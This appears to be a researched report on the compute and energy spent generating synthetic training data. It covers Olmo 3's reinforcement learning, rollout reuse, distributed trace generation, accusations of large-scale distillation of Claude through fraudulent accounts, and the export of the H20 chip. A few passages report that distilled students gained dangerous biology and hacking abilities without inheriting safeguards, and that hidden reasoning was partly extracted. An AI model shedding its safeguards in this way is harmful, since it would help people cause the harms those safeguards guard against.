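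| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Energy | 2.9 MWh | 0.2 MWh | 8.3 MWh |

The model had most of its maths and programming ability before reinforcement learning began. On MATH, the base model scored 40.0 per cent and the fine-tuned model 94.4, although the two tests used different set-ups and the base model had already been trained on some reasoning traces late in pre-training. Reinforcement learning used the most energy of the three final runs and mainly improved instruction following and puzzle solving.

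### Reinforcement learning is mostly generation

The 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models share the same pre-training and the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces. After that, finishing the Think model took 98.5 MWh, and finishing the Instruct model took 5.7 MWh. Morrison and colleagues attribute this 17-fold difference to reinforcement learning, in which the Think model's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and reached as many as 32,768.

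Most of the 98.5 MWh went into writing those rollouts:

| | GPU-hours | Energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | 661 | 0.5 MWh | 0.5% |
| RLVR, updating the model | 27,400 | 12.1 MWh | 12.3% |
| RLVR, generating rollouts | 68,500 | 85.8 MWh | 87.2% |

The chips that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent about 75 per cent of the time waiting for rollouts. In one run that Ettinger and colleagues consider typical, each step took 1,000 seconds and the training chips were busy for 125 seconds.

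The training chips could sit idle because the team needed them mainly for their memory. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, the fewest that could hold the model and everything needed to update it. Each machine had eight H100s. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that inference took about 5 times as much computing as training for this model and 14 times as much for the smaller one. The estimate of 14 follows from the smaller model's 7 generating machines and 2 training machines, which were idle three-quarters of the time. The same calculation gives 10 for the larger model, so 5 may be too low.

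The team left out the frozen reference copy of the model, so generation made up about a quarter of the RLVR run's arithmetic. However, it took 71 per cent of the run's GPU-hours and 88 per cent of its energy.

Overall utilisation was very low. The training chips processed about 18.7 billion tokens, so the run performed about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations in 95,900 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per cent of the chips' peak capacity. This is within the lower of the two ranges that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent. Counting the rollouts that the team generated and discarded would raise the figure somewhat.

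Better software cut a run for the smaller model from 15 days to 6. Rollouts vary in length, so a system that waits for a whole batch to finish leaves chips idle once the short ones are done. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens against a limit of about 32,000, and Ettinger and colleagues calculate that waiting would have wasted up to 54 per cent of the compute. Among other improvements, they started a new rollout whenever one ended and loaded new weights into the generating chips without stopping them. Adding more generating chips doesn't fully solve the problem, because the longest rollouts still hold up the batch.

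The labels "inference" for data generation and "training" for reinforcement learning therefore describe much the same work. Pre-training contrasts more sharply with both. It used 89 per cent of the energy of the final runs, compared with only 5 per cent for generating rollouts. Across the whole project, including development, rollout generation used about 910,000 H100-hours, or roughly 1,140 MWh if the development runs drew as much power as the final ones. Adding Frontier's share brings the energy used to generate text to about 3,200 MWh, around a quarter of all the energy that went into Olmo 3. This total excludes the answers the models generated when the team tested them.

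Other developers divide their machines similarly. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with 8 chips for training and 16 for rollouts, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines for training and a larger one for generation.

### Using the same rollouts twice

Developers usually throw these rollouts away once the model has learned from them, then have the finished model write new answers to train a smaller student. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested whether the old rollouts could replace the new answers.

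They trained three teachers with RLVR, two on maths and one on Python programming, starting from Qwen3 base models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. During training they saved every rollout, its reward and the average probability that the teacher had given its tokens. The students were five base models from several developers, with between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters. Each learned in two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on the problems that the teacher had solved in every saved attempt.
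2. Preference tuning on the problems with both correct and wrong attempts, from the easiest to the hardest. Each pair consisted of one correct and one wrong rollout to the same problem.

When there were several rollouts, they chose the one with the highest probability under the teacher. These rollouts also tended to have high probability under the students, so this selected text close to what a student might generate, without running each student over the whole archive.

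For comparison, they trained the same students in the usual way, on correct answers from eight new attempts per problem by the finished teacher. The table gives the difference from that method in percentage points, averaged over students and tests:

| | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct rollouts chosen at random | −1.95 | −4.44 |
| Two-stage method | −0.37 | +0.89 |

Reusing rollouts carelessly made the students worse. Many of the saved rollouts come from early in the teacher's training, before it had learned its later habits, so a student that copies them at random imitates a mixture of weaker and stronger versions of the teacher. Preference tuning alone was also unreliable. One student, Gemma-2-2B, scored 4.3 per cent on MATH-500 with preference tuning alone and 17.1 per cent when it was fine-tuned first.

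The two-stage method also worked when the teacher was trained on other problems, though less well. With a teacher trained on a different collection of competition maths, students scored 1.5 points lower on MATH-500 than with new answers. They scored 4.3 points lower when answers were reused at random.

With the 4-billion-parameter teachers, reuse avoided generating 58.3 million tokens for maths and 17.6 million for programming. These savings are small, since by the 2N rule an H100 at 10 per cent utilisation could generate the maths tokens in a little over an hour. The method also adds a second stage of training for the student. The savings could matter more in larger projects. Olmo 3's main RLVR run trained on 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts, 85 per cent as many as in the whole fine-tuning dataset. Tiwari and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's published recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra produces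 about 1.46 million rollouts, more than twice the number of reasoning samples that DeepSeek kept for R1.

It isn't yet clear whether the method works at that size, because Tiwari and colleagues used small teachers, tested only subjects where answers can be checked automatically, and trained each student once per method. If it does work, a developer that already runs reinforcement learning would get training data for smaller models with almost no extra inference.

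### Traces from scattered chips

Frontier is a supercomputer built for scientific work, with thousands of chips connected by a fast network. The institute's use of it shows that one site can generate data and another can train on it, with only text passing between them. At about four bytes per token, the whole fine-tuning dataset would take up some 90 gigabytes. The institute's example doesn't show that a company could generate training data on the chips that serve its customers, which have to be available when demand is high.

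Prime Intellect, an American company that pools computers from many owners, has generated traces on much more scattered hardware. For its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), contributors around the world ran DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 on machines with eight H200 chips each. They produced two million responses to maths, programming and science problems, and the company checked them and kept about 900,000 for fine-tuning.

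The contributors supplied 60,000 exaFLOPs, or 6 × 10²² operations. By the 2N rule, generating two million responses of at most 12,000 tokens takes less than 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, so the 6 × 10²² figure probably describes what the chips could have done at full speed. If so, it corresponds to about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 67 GPU-seconds for each trace Prime Intellect kept. That is three times the GPU time DeepSeek used per sample for R1, but Prime Intellect didn't need its own cluster. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on some 800,000 of the traces did much better overall than OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on 114,000 traces, but the Qwen model did worse on Python competition problems.

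The company's next dataset used a wider range of machines. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined over three days in the summer of 2025 and helped produce four million traces. At least 736 of the GPUs were H100s or H200s in data-centre machines, and the others included many gaming cards.

A gaming card can't hold a model as large as R1. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes how a group of machines can share one. Each machine stores a few consecutive layers of the network, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next machine. The last machine picks the token and sends it back to the first to start the next one. But in the company's published example configuration, R1 runs on a single machine with eight H200s or on a pair of large data-centre machines, so the gaming cards may have run mostly the smaller models.

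R1 wrote traces for fine-tuning. The three smaller models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, attempted the problems so that the company could label each one by how often they solved it. Developers can use these labels to choose problems for reinforcement learning, as the institute did when it filtered problems on Frontier.

When the machines belong to strangers, a contributor could run a model that needs less computation and pass off its answers as R1's, a risk that doesn't arise with a supercomputer or a company's own servers. Prime Intellect had each machine submit a compact record of its intermediate calculations, which the company could check with about a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to repeat the work.

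Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on some of these traces, taking about 105,000 examples from the verified part of SYNTHETIC-2. In an early test, they compared data sources by adding at most 100,000 examples from each to a base of 100,000 OpenThoughts traces. Adding SYNTHETIC-2 raised the average score from 39.2 to 47.3 per cent, more than any other source did, though some of the gain may come from having more data.

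Chips in different locations can also generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. The *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report* describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Rollout generation ran separately from the model updates and used most of the compute. According to the report, consumer-grade cards can do this work. The machines received new weights while generating rollouts, so they didn't have to stop and wait.

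### How far this extends to large companies

Companies at the frontier publish nothing as detailed as the Olmo 3 figures. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went into the final training runs of released models:

| | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
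| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Total spending for the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, comes from the documents they filed before going public. The cost of the final runs is estimated from assumed utilisation and rental prices, so their share of total spending is uncertain. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. Without them, it falls to 12.2 per cent, with a plausible range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent.

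Olmo 3's final runs took a similar share, 18 per cent of the H100-hours and 16 per cent of the energy once Frontier is included. But the similarity doesn't show how the companies spent the rest. Denain and Wu name synthetic data as one part of it, along with experiments, basic research and unreleased models, and they have no separate figure for any of these. If generating data had taken the same share of OpenAI's spending as it took of Olmo 3's energy, it would have cost about $800 million in 2024. The true amount could be far smaller or larger.

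Beam, an open-weights model from the American company Reflection, provides better evidence for reinforcement learning on a large scale. It has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Reflection used as many as 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training, so about 82 per cent were used for generation. In four weeks they produced over 100 million rollouts, including those from test runs and from the final merging of two specialist models. Olmo 3's main run trained on fewer than two million. Reflection reports that Beam's abilities were still improving as it added computing, with no sign of levelling off.

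## Training on the answers of a competitor's model

A developer can pay another company for a model's answers and train on those instead of running the teacher itself. The teacher runs on the other company's serving hardware, and the buyer needs chips only for the steps that follow. Muennighoff and colleagues did this on a small scale when they had a Gemini model write 59,000 traces. In 2026 the practice became the subject of a dispute between the United States and China, after American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of using it on a very large scale and in breach of the sellers' terms. If the accusations are right, chips serving paying customers can also generate training data, a point that Olmo 3 left open.

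### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned programming, software tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against written criteria, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning instead of text to imitate.

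Seven months later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much larger numbers:

| | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

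These add up to about 190 million, more than 11 times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. In June, Anthropic had told two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The later figure is compatible with this if traffic grew quickly. The other 122 million exchanges would average about 2.2 million a day over the following eight weeks, and Anthropic puts the daily peak at nearly 3 million.

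Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader claims on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Scale alone can't establish that, since a developer can buy a lot of text that adds little to its model.

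Some of the agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek couldn't have used those two models to train the original V3 and R1, so the agencies may mean later versions.

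*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and these plans helped to train a smaller model to organise such teams.

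The researchers published these projects openly, and the one with a published count is small. The review is good evidence that the practice has become ordinary in Chinese research and industry, but weak evidence about how much it has contributed to the leading Chinese models. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

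### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), a spokesperson called the allegations false and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne.

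The companies have said much less. Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters about its review. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge, about OpenAI's models. According to a 2025 Scientific American report, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web.

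It is doubtful that training on a competitor's answers is theft in law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that a buyer of answers never accesses the model's weights or code, that copyright doesn't protect text no human wrote, and that ordinary outputs are hardly secret. Breaking a seller's terms is a separate legal question, and using false identities to get access may be a crime. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it will taint a technique that universities and businesses depend on, but supports stopping the abuse of access.

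### From exchanges to tokens

To compare these figures with the trace datasets, one has to guess how many tokens an exchange contains. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000. The table adds a lower figure of 1,000:

| | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
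| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| All three | 16.55 million | 17 billion | 166 billion | 414 billion |
| All five, September report | 190 million | 190 billion | 1,900 billion | 4,750 billion |

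DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 4.3 billion tokens, the 1.2 million OpenThoughts traces contain about 14 billion, and the fine-tuning data for the larger Olmo 3 model contains about 22 billion. The February exchanges contain roughly as many tokens as one large open dataset under the lowest assumption, and nearly eight times as many as the Olmo 3 data under the middle one. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

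The lower end is more plausible for three reasons. When a model works as an agent, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so many of the tokens in an exchange are old text. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the September total would equal 13 per cent of the tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, far more than anyone is known to use for fine-tuning. The agencies also described billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which fits a figure nearer 1,000 if they meant those words precisely.

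Many exchanges with a competitor's model don't become training examples. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June and reports that most of them were used to clean up text Z.ai had already collected. Lambert describes this as the typical use, in which a developer spends many tokens refining existing data to get a few good ones.

The number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. A thousand well-chosen traces were enough to greatly improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. A better reason than their number to doubt that DeepSeek gained much is that its models could already reason at length, so the easy gain Qwen made was no longer available to them.

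### What the buyer saves

The compute used to generate the answers isn't worth much. If Claude ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's live service, generating 166 billion tokens would take about 25,000 GPU-hours. Training a model of V3's size on them once would take another 30,000, or 1.1 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. Claude may well be larger and slower, but even several times as many GPU-hours for generation would be modest for a company that trains large models.

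The buyer avoids the cost of building the teacher. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a dataset as large as R1's fine-tuning data would cost $43,000. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 to create that data, but over $5 million to train R1 and its base model. In the earlier formula, where a student costs T/n + S, the cost of the answers replaces T. The seller has already paid for the teacher and spreads that cost over all its customers.

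The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. On these figures, buying a few billion tokens would add little to the total. The larger omission would be the seller's spending on its own model, which doesn't appear in the accounts of the student model's developer.

Buying answers also helps companies get around a shortage of chips. Lambert points out that companies with more money than they can spend on computing have few other ways to get more, and that access to a model is much easier to arrange than tens of thousands of smuggled GPUs. A former Alibaba engineer gave AsiaOne a similar reason. A team can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

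Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about export controls, arguing that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation. This applies only to the steps that the buyer carries out. Anthropic's model generates the answers on chips from Anthropic's own suppliers. Fine-tuning on those answers takes fairly little compute, but the reinforcement learning that follows needs many chips.

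### Answers without the reasoning

Leading American companies now hide their models' full reasoning traces from customers. OpenAI has done so from the start. Google began hiding Gemini's after initially showing them, and Interconnects suggests that distillation was probably part of the reason. Anthropic reports that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

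Summarizing a trace removes much of what makes it valuable. A summary gives the steps that worked but usually leaves out the doubts, checks and abandoned attempts, which were nearly essential for training the OpenThoughts students. Nathan Lambert considers data without the reasoning tokens very hard to train on. On-policy distillation isn't possible either, because the seller doesn't provide the token probabilities it needs.

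A buyer that receives only the final answer can still use it as the answer key for rejection sampling, but it must then generate the reasoning traces on its own chips. If the buyer's model succeeds once in 100 attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the buyer generates a million tokens for each accepted trace. With visible reasoning, the seller's model would have supplied a trace in 10,000 tokens. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes most of the reduction in compute on the problems where a strong teacher helps most.

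Other kinds of output lose less value without the reasoning. An agent has to show its actions, such as the commands it runs and the code it changes, or it couldn't do the customer's work. Grades and newly written practice problems are also useful without reasoning. The campaigns Anthropic describes focused heavily on agent work and programming, which fits this, though these are also the areas where Claude is strongest.

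The protection isn't complete either. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that anyone had obtained full hidden traces, but in September Anthropic reported that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had done so to some extent. Anthropic has since added further safeguards.

### How much of the gap it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj thinks nobody knows enough to say, and proposes that the US government's AI testing centre study the question. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has also said that good quantitative analysis is lacking.

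Anthropic's evidence comes partly from its own experiments, in which it reports that distillation gave significant gains in programming, agent work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that the gains spread to subjects the exchanges hardly covered, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking, while Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Both findings agree with public experiments, in which training on AIME solutions improved a Qwen model's science score and a student model trained on harmless traces became more likely to answer harmful requests. But "significant" is too vague to compare with the gap between two countries' models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and publicly supports export controls.

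The best attempt to quantify the effect is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together. The analysis considers three ways to close the gap. Inventing better algorithms probably favours the richer companies, which can run more experiments, and both sides can copy published ideas. Training on a stronger model's output is the only one of the three that clearly helps the poorer companies more.

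Epoch AI first considers the models distilled from R1. Distillation improved their GPQA Diamond scores as much as several times more pre-training compute would have, and their MATH scores as much as a hundred times more or above. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that narrow benchmarks exaggerate the benefit. OpenAI's mini models are a better guide to performance across a wider range of tasks. They are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes compute several times more effective, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it.

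DeepSeek trained R1's students only on text, although the analysis treats them as having learned from the teacher's probabilities. That makes the result more relevant to bought answers. But the text included complete reasoning traces, so the result probably overstates what a buyer gets from a model that hides its traces.

A tenfold gap in computing is hard to close with bought answers. If the answers replace a share f of the computing that a developer would otherwise need, and require almost none themselves, the developer's budget goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as far. The budget goes twice as far if f is one half, but to make up for a tenfold gap, f would have to be nine-tenths. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Bought answers replace only some of those experiments.

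Reinforcement learning also limits f, because another model's text can't replace the student's own attempts. Lambert makes this his main argument against the accusers in Interconnects, since generating those attempts takes most of the compute at that stage. He still considers bought answers clearly useful when a developer enters a new field. For example, American models are far ahead on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. A Chinese developer could start with a set of answers from one of them, but would still have to do a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning.

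Developers can also get a first set of examples elsewhere, or do without one, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Human experts can write worked solutions, as they do for American developers through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts. Anyone can download traces from open models or use those models to generate new ones. Losing access to Claude would make this stage slower and more expensive, but would be unlikely to stop a company that already had a good reinforcement learning system.

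The argument from reinforcement learning has a weakness, however, because a strong model can contribute to that stage without writing any of the student's attempts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests and to judge other models' outputs. DeepSeek credits most of its recent post-training gains to better tasks and environments, so such help could matter more than copied answers. Lambert replies that graders in reinforcement learning are unreliable and that nobody could afford to use the strongest Claude model for grading. Those objections apply to grading during a run, but not to writing the tasks, which a developer pays for only once.

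The US agencies report that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He also doubts that the strongest models make the best teachers. MiniMax's staff seem to have had more faith in newer teachers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during their campaign, they moved nearly half of their requests to it within 24 hours.

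Comparisons between companies are inconclusive. In July, Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had some of China's strongest models but the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February figures. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, so the count no longer looks small, though exchanges from July 2026 can't have helped the models DeepSeek had already released. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent companies distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups need it less. But Alibaba, a large technology group, accounted for four-fifths of the exchanges in the September report, which fits that theory poorly.

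Distillation also doesn't strictly limit a student model to its teacher's performance. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. Reinforcement learning after distillation can make a student better than its teacher in a particular field, and the student's developer has to supply the compute for it.

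### American students of Chinese models

American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from QwQ and R1. Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began its supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an article from the American investment firm Sequoia Capital. The article also cites an estimate that Qwen models were the basis for 69 per cent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

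Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from it. An open teacher also lets its user see every reasoning token and the model's token probabilities, which makes on-policy distillation possible, and no seller can withdraw access. But the user has to find the chips to run it. A developer short of compute may therefore prefer a closed teacher that runs on someone else's hardware, while one with spare chips may get more from a weaker open model.

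American developers also train on the answers of American rivals' models. Elon Musk testified in a trial against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

If answers bought from competitors' models are central to Chinese progress, cutting them off should slow it visibly. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards during 2026, which created something like a natural experiment because it changed one of the Chinese developers' inputs and was outside their control.

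Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two unnamed people confirmed the delay, and one attributed it partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work.

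This is very weak as an experiment. The causal claim about Z.ai comes from one anonymous person and is qualified by the word "partly". GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.ai's previous releases, and developers often miss their targets when they scale up that much. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar model that kept its access to Claude.

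Another possible cause of delay emerged the same month, when the United States began to require licences for large amounts of overseas computing sold to Chinese companies. The person who blamed the safeguards said Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On that account, the safeguards had contributed to a delay of perhaps a month or two, and it would be hard to tell how much of any further delay was due to them rather than to the shortage of chips.

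The companies also adapted. According to the same Reuters report, cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The safeguards therefore tested how the companies fared without two preferred teachers while others were still available. Three days before the story appeared, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on its existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The release doesn't prove that Z.ai can do without Claude either, because Z.ai still had the text it had already collected.

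Comparing skills within a single developer's models would give better evidence. If progress slowed in the fields where the company had relied on bought answers, but continued elsewhere with the same supply of chips, the safeguards would be the likely cause. The reported forecasts instead give more weight to computing capacity. Moonshot rents much of its training capacity abroad, and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that rented capacity.

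## The dispute over exporting Nvidia's H20 inference chip to China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips best suited to training large models. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within those limits. The chip is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and Nvidia sold it mainly for running models. If generated text can replace much of the more compute-intensive training, such a chip also helps to build new models, and controls aimed only at training chips do not fully restrict that work.

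### Fast memory, slow arithmetic

The table compares the H20 with the H100, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The memory figures come from *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and the arithmetic speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. The last four rows apply Erdil's simple model of inference and the 6N rule to a 32-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and assume 40 per cent utilisation in training.

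| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Time to read the weights once | 16 ms | 19 ms |
| Arithmetic to generate one token | 0.43 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 37 requests | about 300 requests |
| Training speed | 310 tokens/s | 2,060 tokens/s |

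When a chip generates text for only a few requests at once, it spends nearly all its time reading weights, so the H20 is about a fifth faster. Somala likewise reports that, at small batch sizes, the H20's peak tokens per second are 20 per cent higher and its delay between tokens is 25 per cent shorter. Training uses the arithmetic units much more fully, and the H20 takes nearly seven times as long to do it.

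A developer generating training data would prefer large batches. The H100 is faster for large batches of short requests, taking 19 milliseconds per step with 300 requests in a batch, while the H20 takes 130. The H20 can be faster for long reasoning traces because its memory holds more of them at once. Each request needs its own cache, which takes up about 2.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token trace in a typical model of this size. After loading the weights, a single H100 has room for 6 such caches and an H20 for 12. Each chip then takes about 24 milliseconds to read everything in its memory, so the H20 produces twice as many tokens in the same time. If eight chips share one copy of the model, the H20's lead falls to about 20 per cent.

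The H20 does worse with DeepSeek's models, whose compressed caches allow much larger batches. In the LMSYS test, each H100 generated about 2,800 tokens a second, which takes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by the 2N rule, or 70 per cent of the H20's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Attention in these models requires a lot of additional arithmetic, so an H20 would be unlikely to match the H100's speed.

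### The argument for a ban

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, called for an end to H20 exports in spring 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, or about $12,000 each, which would have more than doubled China's stock. IFP argued that inference had become critical to building frontier models because developers use it to generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning. Somala and Ord also describe a feedback loop in which each reasoning model generates data for a better successor.

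IFP describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster. That is true by number of chips, but 1.3 million H20s equal only about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, or roughly one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.5 million H100s. The order therefore looks more alarming if generation makes up a larger share of a developer's work.

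The argument needs four things to be true:

- The H20 is good at generating text.
- Generation is a large part of the work of building a model.
- More generated text makes a better model.
- Chinese developers have few other ways to generate it.

The H20 is good at generation, with the partial exception of DeepSeek-type models. The other three claims are less certain.

### How much generation a developer needs

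DeepSeek used 5,000 H800 GPU-hours to generate R1's fine-tuning data, an amount of compute almost any developer could obtain. Even if an H20 took three times as long as an H800, 64 H20s would finish the job in ten days. Export controls can't prevent generation on this scale unless they leave a country with almost no modern chips.

Generating data for Olmo 3 took 4.87 million hours on AMD processors. The same work would take about 2 million H20-hours if memory bandwidth is the limit and about 6 million if arithmetic speed is. A developer with 1,000 H20s, worth about $12 million at the price in the Chinese orders, would need between 80 days and nine months. That is a serious expense for a university or a small company, and chip supply could well limit what they can do. The expense is minor for the three companies that placed the orders, since 1.3 million H20s could do the work in under five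 hours.

Chip supply starts to limit large companies when they run reinforcement learning at the scale of Reflection's Beam model, which used up to 8,576 GB300 chips for inference alone. It would take about 17,000 H20s to match those chips' memory bandwidth and well over 100,000 to match their arithmetic speed. A company that trains several such models a year, and runs the experiments that precede them, could use much of the Chinese order.

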